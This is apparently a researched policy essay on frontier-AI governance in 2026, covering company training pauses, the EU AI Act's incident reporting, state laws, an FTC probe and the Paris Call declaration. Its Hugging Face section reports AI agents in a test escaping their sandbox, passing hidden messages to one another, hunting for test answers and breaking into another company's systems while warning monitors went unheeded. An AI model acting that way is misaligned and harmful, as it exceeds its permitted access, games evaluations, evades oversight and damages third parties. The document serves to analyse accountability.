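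OpenAI and Anthropic have both interrupted some of their own work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Neither the Accord nor OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators gives an outsider the right to issue that order.

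Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a large model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

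The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or at most about 7 per cent of its length. A likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can begin in January with better methods. Its competitors have not stopped either.

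This estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for the delay to change the pace of AI much. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its models harder to steal or misuse. METR's embedded staff are well placed to report whether it does.

Anthropic delayed releasing Mythos voluntarily. The campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning, in the third version of its safety policy, a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei responded with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including the Mythos delay and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the losses were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.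 The list shows that Anthropic is sometimes willing to make sacrifices, but it does not replace the commitment, because a company that slows down at its own discretion can also decide to speed up again.

### Who should set the pace?

David Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics at George Washington University, objects that companies should not set the pace at all. How fast to develop a technology that might transform the economy or cause a catastrophe is a political question. Amodei and Altman know more than most legislators about what their models can do, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. They also profit from the technology, so the public has reason to doubt their judgement even when they are sincere.

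The companies' main reply is that law is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and notes that within four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If developers waited for Congress before taking precautions, they would probably take them too late.

That is a good argument for voluntary precautions, but not for relying on them permanently. Writing a statute takes years, but an agency that already has legal authority can act in hours. American aviation regulators can ground an entire type of aircraft by emergency order, without a new law. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic was fast enough, whatever its faults.

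Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. His November essay proposes legislation with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can take over its own development, and control of the overall pace. He also needs the government's help because rivals that agree among themselves to slow down could face antitrust claims. His first essay acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between developers are legally difficult.

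Until such a law exists, Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that this approach can work but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. If even the safest company's precautions are inadequate, copying them will not be enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but Huang and Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express.

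Companies also influence how much the law regulates them. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but Calvin objected that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei now opposes broad federal preemption of state laws. This fits his argument better, because if Congress is too slow to keep up with AI, it makes little sense to ask it to remove laws that states have already passed.

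## Law with penalties: the EU AI Act and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The European Union already has some of the law that Amodei wants from Congress. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes developers of the most capable models test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. A few weeks before that date, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act required it to.

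### What the Act requires

The Act applies directly in every member state and covers foreign companies that offer their models there. Legislators first wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in ARI's proposal for an American law. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and keep the model secure. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that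 enforces these rules. The reporting duty, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, explains how to meet these duties. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI had signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The Code is more specific than the Act about incidents, and gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

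The duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers the office can now use in sequence: demanding documents, conducting its own evaluation of a model, and requiring the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

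The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, as TechStory notes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in isolated virtual computers, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see everything the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet, where they looked for the test's answers. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for them there, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

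About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part. No human had told them to attack anyone. Some agents described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning and did not join.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests, but the leaders handling the repair did not know about the message board. OpenAI later found that the monitoring it now uses would have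 alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Who was told, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It informed law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and publicly admitted its part on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. By 31 July both companies had briefed the Commission, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

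OpenAI also filed a formal incident report. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed in September that a report had arrived but declined to say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, complained that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible. That became less true on 26 August, when the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation alongside OpenAI's full report. But OpenAI had arranged that investigation, and the AI Office did not conduct one.

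Other cases soon came to light.

| Incident in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May to July | Used a website for software developers as a message board | None |
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages | None |
| Australian health portal, June | Breached a government website | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into a company's internal systems | Yes, on an undisclosed date |

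Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed what happened at the wiki and RubyGems. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on the wiki. ABC Color linked OpenAI's incident report to the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later reported that OpenAI had told the AI Office only about Hugging Face. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

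### When is an attack a "serious incident"?

The most detailed analysis of the reporting duty is *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Herbosch finds two gaps in the law, either of which could let a developer avoid disclosing an attack by its own model.

The first gap comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading,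 then, OpenAI had no serious incident to report.

The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code does the same. Their examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Herbosch thinks this reading is right because the duty exists to keep regulators informed about dangerous models. It is probably the best reading of the law's purpose, but neither document binds the courts, and judges may be reluctant to uphold a fine that depends on guidelines that go further than the statute.

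The second gap is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the European market.

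Herbosch relies instead on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, just before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributes even indirectly, and once one model on the market brings the attack under the Act, a proper report must describe the unreleased model too. This argument is sound, but it depends on a coincidence. If OpenAI had been testing only the research model, it could have claimed much more plausibly that the attack was outside the Commission's authority.

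Herbosch suspects that OpenAI's silence about RubyGems shows how narrowly developers may read the duty. But OpenAI may sincerely consider the RubyGems episode harmless, and it may have reported the Australian breach without saying so publicly. It is also unclear whether a breach of an Australian government website concerns European regulators. All four incidents began before 2 August. The duty to report already existed then, but the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it.

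The Commission could settle much of this by amending its guidelines. Herbosch wants them to confirm that attacks by a model count, and to cover near misses that reveal a materially higher risk. He also suggests extending the duty to unreleased models that act inside the EU, though he doubts the present Act would support this. Finally, he suggests shielding companies from punishment when they report, as aviation does. This would encourage honesty, but it should not cover companies that ignored clear warnings, or they could escape a fine by confessing.

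### The AI Office's first case

The AI Office sent its first information requests in August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

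On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the monitoring rules matter at least as much as the duty to report.

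The answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is studying the answers.

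Under that theory, the Commission would not have to argue over what counts as a serious incident, because the duty to assess and reduce risks is separate from the duty to report. It would still have to overcome the research exemption. OpenAI's detailed public list of the warnings it missed would help the Commission's case. Filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a candid report can help a regulator build a case, so lawyers may advise the next company to disclose less.

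A fine would hurt more than the ones xAI faces in Mississippi, but not enough to threaten either company. Three per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $2 billion. The legal maximum depends on the previous financial year's turnover, which understates the current size of a company growing this fast. An order to withdraw a model from all 27 EU countries would be a far stronger threat.

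The AI Office also needs people who can question the companies' engineers on equal terms. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 staff, could interview company employees during investigations and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful of these, since some OpenAI employees had seen warnings that the company's leaders did not hear about.

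### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor's amendments brought it closer to California's law, as MultiState (2025) had predicted they might.

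| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A state office |
| Deadline | No fixed period, but five days under the Code for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
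| Hugging Face attack | Reported, though the duty is disputed | Below the threshold | Before the law takes effect in January 2027 |

An official from California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The threshold is high. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that a developer must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, only if someone dies or is injured. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal an American company's best model without the company having to tell California. LawAI wants developers to report such events whether or not anyone is hurt, and wants the state to be able to compel testimony and examine the systems involved.

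The public may not hear about an incident even when a developer reports it. CalMatters (2025) found that citizens cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, though the governor and legislators can see them, sometimes with redactions. Large developers must also give the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could be valuable because they cover internal use, and the research model that led the attack was never for sale. However, they will contain less if a developer assesses its risks less thoroughly.

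Outsiders also can't easily tell whether SB 53 is being enforced. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, so if the state won a case, the penalty would matter to OpenAI mainly as bad publicity.

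The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026 under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, rather than under an AI law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs models.

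The FTC can make executives answer questions under oath, which California's emergency services office cannot do under SB 53. But the FTC's main purpose is to protect consumers, and Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's conduct, not a misled customer. It also sets no standard in advance, so developers may learn what the law required of them only after an incident.

### Who shaped the rules?

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or law serves the industry it is meant to control. There is good evidence that companies influenced these laws. In 2023 OpenAI asked EU officials to weaken the draft AI Act, and legislators adopted some of its suggestions, as Weatherbed reported from documents obtained by Time. One dispute was over whether to treat every general-purpose system as "high risk". European companies, including Mistral, also lobbied for lighter rules, and late that year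 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves under codes of conduct.

They did not succeed, and the final Act gave those developers binding duties that the Commission's original proposal had lacked. The industry did better in California, where legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Without the second change, the state might have received a report about the Hugging Face incident. It is difficult to say which company's lobbying, if any, produced each amendment.

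OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025. After the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This weakens any suspicion critics may have that OpenAI now wants rules too expensive for smaller competitors, though that is a fair concern about AI regulation in general. OpenAI had also just published an account of its own agents attacking another company, which would readily explain its change of position.

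Companies can influence regulators in subtler ways than lobbying. Regulators depend on developers for most of what they know about frontier models, and experts move between governments, research institutes and companies. LawAI says its director advised the AI Office on the Code of Practice, so the institute is not a wholly detached judge of how courts should read the Code. Still, the AI Office is not behaving like a typical captured regulator. It has rejected the companies' voluntary documents as inadequate and is considering formal proceedings.

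### Can one market hold foreign companies to account?

Being based in San Francisco gives OpenAI and Anthropic little protection from EU law. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can fine it for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation, as a lawyer explained to The Next Web. The fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company cannot reduce it by selling less in Europe. The EU similarly used its market to make foreign companies obey its data protection law.

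The companies have so far answered the AI Office's questions, which suggests that they value access to the European market enough to cooperate. They gave Hugging Face's home regulators no comparable right to an explanation. But the Commission cannot easily search a laboratory in California, and its power to withdraw models from sale covers only those already on sale. The Act also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes, so some of the most important strategic capabilities fall outside it.

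Cost, which some companies complain about, is a weak objection for the most capable models. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs millions of dollars, so the strictest duties affect few small firms, and a company with that much to spend can usually afford the paperwork. LawAI expects AI to make much of that paperwork cheaper, though it acknowledges that automation would not remove the cost of a compulsory delay. Companies also have to pay for security and testing, but a responsible developer should pay for these anyway.

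Withdrawal is a more serious possibility. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU an AI model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. When a company does this, Europeans lose a useful product, while the company can keep developing it elsewhere. The EU spent months seeking access to Claude Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. During that time, European defenders had more reason to want the model than Anthropic had to sell it to them. A company would lose a great deal by leaving Europe permanently, but much less by delaying one release.

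The US government may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the companies. When the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. A fine on OpenAI could therefore cost European carmakers more than it costs OpenAI, and the Commission has to consider this even if its legal case is strong. The US government can also block access to the product. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic cut off foreign users within hours, and a similar order covering Europe would deprive the AI Office of its main leverage.

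## Companies signing beside governments: the Paris Call of November 2026

The EU can regulate American developers only through its own market, and the US government can interfere with that. A treaty could reach further, but treaties take years and bind only states. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France tried a quicker approach, holding a meeting, mostly by video, of about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers. Six governments and ten AI companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It has no legal force, but it contains promises from the companies as well as the governments. In most international texts on AI, states make the promises and only urge companies to behave well.

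According to ABC Color, the French presidency described the declaration as the first of its kind to include commitments from companies. This is true at most for declarations on frontier AI. In 2018 Macron launched a similar Paris Call on cybersecurity, which Microsoft, Google and Facebook supported alongside dozens of states. The 2019 Christchurch Call against online terrorist content also combined governments and technology companies.

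### Who signed

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, as did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia and four research and civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same states and companies.

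Other sources give different counts. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names only the seven companies that attended the meeting. All seven signed, as did Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, making ten. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI, and nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those nine states are the same ones whose heads of state or government took part in the meeting. At least one entry is wrong, because Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reports that Japan declined to sign. The Dutch government probably published an early draft of the list.

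The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to voluntary promises in general, but neither seems to have explained why it did not sign this one. Of the six companies behind the Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call.

### Attending without signing

Japan has given the clearest explanation. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that governments should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The news agency Jiji Press reported that he also said France had announced the meeting only late in the previous week, and that Japan attended to present its own policies. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that international cooperation was essential, and Japan hopes to host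 an AI summit soon (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). Japan's caution was reasonable, because a few days is little time to study a text that touches on liability law.

Britain gave no public reason for not signing. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham joining the call but does not mention a signature. Burnham plans his own AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He may have wanted to avoid committing to a French text that the United States had not accepted, though this is a guess. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part on behalf of a government that opposes international AI rules. Sierra Leone's reasons are unknown.

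The European Commission did not take part either, although it is the only body that can fine most of these companies under a law written for frontier AI.

### What each side promised

In some parts of the declaration the signatories "commit" to do something, while in others they only "recognize" that it matters.

| | Firm promises | Weaker statements |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose what models can do, their limits and known risks; build ways to shut down models they control | Support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards |
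| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm |
| Everyone | Create a common framework for assessing risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a public repository; comply with national safety standards | Recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |

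The promise of shutdown mechanisms is the developers' most useful one, because it covers training and internal use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. OpenAI already has a system for halting such jobs, and other signatories may now have to build one. But the promise covers only models within a developer's control. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models, and neither can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that the promise gives no outsider the power to order a shutdown.

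Developers promised to disclose risks but did not say to whom or when. ABC Color reported that they would inform the public, but that promise does not include the word "publicly". A company could arguably keep it by briefing a regulator in private.

The promise on outside evaluation is weaker still. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could keep doing so and claim to have honoured the declaration. Anthropic already lets METR's staff work inside the company, which goes well beyond anything it promised in Paris.

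Governments were careful too. Their only firm promise as a separate group is to let employees and others report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could matter a great deal, since some OpenAI staff saw warning signs that their leaders missed. But most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign. A Norwegian official can receive a complaint from an engineer in California but can do little to protect the engineer's job.

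Governments only recognised a need for clearer liability law, both to protect people who suffer harm and to give companies "legal certainty". These aims can conflict. A low cap on damages, for example, would give companies a lot of certainty but leave victims worse off.

The strongest shared promise is to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, these standards include the EU's AI Act, which companies must obey anyway. The promise adds least in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, because Congress has set no such standards for frontier models and the administration's framework is secret and voluntary.

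The repository could be more valuable. Each developer now describes its tests in its own way, which makes it hard to compare risks across companies. Signatories agreed to publish findings in a standard format, and suggested including the tests themselves and records of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. But nobody has the job of running the repository, and each signatory can apparently decide which of its findings are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic had just redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of its progress.

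Signatories also commit to information sharing and early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening incident reporting and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No signatory has to report any particular incident to anyone by any date.

The Élysée and Dutch versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. The omission makes little practical difference, because none of the specific commitments creates a way to verify the others.

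### What happened to the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The governments signed separate declarations. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

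This was more specific than anything developers promised in the Paris Call, and it had a deadline. Around the time of the Paris summit, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Mistral AI, which has now also signed the Paris Call, was among the eight that had not published one.

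Governments did little about the missing frameworks. The frameworks were due at the AI Action Summit, but its official *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* merely "note[s] the voluntary commitments" from earlier meetings. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing. Google denied this, and no body could decide who was right.

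Publishing a framework was also easier than keeping to it. Anthropic published one on time but later dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop models with intolerable risks.

The Seoul list was also broader. It included Google, Meta, Amazon and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). No Chinese company signed the Paris Call, and only five of its ten corporate signatories had signed in Seoul.

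### The governments' own proposals

Governments have asked for more when they signed without companies. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing before release, and outside experts with enough access to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

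| Text | Signatories | Testing | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Against limits each company sets | Mainly the companies |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 states and intergovernmental bodies | No requirement | Nobody |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory before release | Outside experts and perhaps a new international body |
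| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and four other groups | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | National authorities, under their own laws |

Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both of the 2026 texts, asking for compulsory testing and then, within seven weeks, accepting a much looser promise. They may see the Paris Call as a step towards compulsory testing, and it does mention the September statement with approval, but it contains neither the mandatory tests nor the new body. It is not public who proposed the softer wording, so it would be unfair to blame the companies. France had not signed the September statement and may have had its own reasons to prefer something milder.

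The Paris meeting also followed one in June, when leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its newest models. The other leaders had just seen how quickly their countries could lose access to American AI, which gave them a reason to deal with the companies directly. However, the companies could not have promised to keep the models available, because the order came from their own government.

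### The United States, China and the UN

The American position has been fairly consistent under President Trump. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. In September 2025, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

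A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created two institutions, neither of which controls anything: a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research without recommending policies, and both institutions deal only with non-military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The panel can help poorer countries understand the risks without relying on developers' descriptions, but it cannot require companies to give it data.

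China prefers to work through the UN and bodies it would host. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and China published an action plan that stresses shared standards and help for developing countries. These proposals appeal to states that richer countries leave out of their meetings. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. But China's proposals offer outsiders no clear way to check what Chinese developers do, and China signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call.

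Burnham hopes to bring the United States and China into what he calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims, including human control over AI, quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. Because the G20 includes both countries, the compact has a better chance than the Paris Call of covering the leading developers, but either country could block it. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact would take and that Britain expects to spend the next year in private talks. Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reports that Trump has rejected the idea of global rules.

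### Can soft promises lead to hard ones?

Critics of the Paris Call mostly accept its aims but object to its lack of enforcement. The French AI safety group CeSIA raised this objection. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He pointed to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. An agreement to "recognize the value" of better reporting would not have required OpenAI to tell them.

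Defenders of soft law reply that binding rules often begin as loose declarations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 had no enforcement, but states turned much of it into treaties by 1966. Those treaties came into force only in 1976, which is a discouragingly slow precedent for AI. Chesterman gives a faster example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, but thinks major changes to international institutions usually require a crisis.

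AI safety frameworks are a better example. A few companies published them voluntarily in 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so in Seoul in 2024. In September 2025 California made publication a legal duty for large developers, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a similar provision. Legislators could copy an existing practice, and companies found it harder to call that practice impossible. The Seoul commitments were therefore more useful than their compliance record suggests, although California and the EU might have acted without them.

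By this argument, the Paris Call has some value, mainly for the shutdown mechanisms and the standard format for test results, which a legislature could adopt fairly easily. The argument doesn't support the vaguer parts, since a law cannot require companies to do whatever is "appropriate". Only six governments back the Paris Call, too few to show a broad consensus, but more could join because it remains open for signature. The United States at first stayed out of both the 2018 cybersecurity call and the Christchurch Call, then joined them in 2021 under a new president.

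Non-binding promises can also take the place of binding ones. Politicians get credit for announcing a declaration and very little for checking a year later whether anyone kept it. On 4 December, less than four weeks after the Paris meeting, the major AI companies gathered in London for another set of principles, which King Charles III helped unveil, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

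### What a company's signature is worth

A signature adds a little accountability by giving journalists, legislators and employees a written promise to cite against the company, as the British parliamentarians did with Google. As with the White House Accord, a consumer protection agency might treat a broken promise as deception. Hugging Face, a victim of OpenAI's agents, signed the same text as OpenAI and can point to it if something similar happens.

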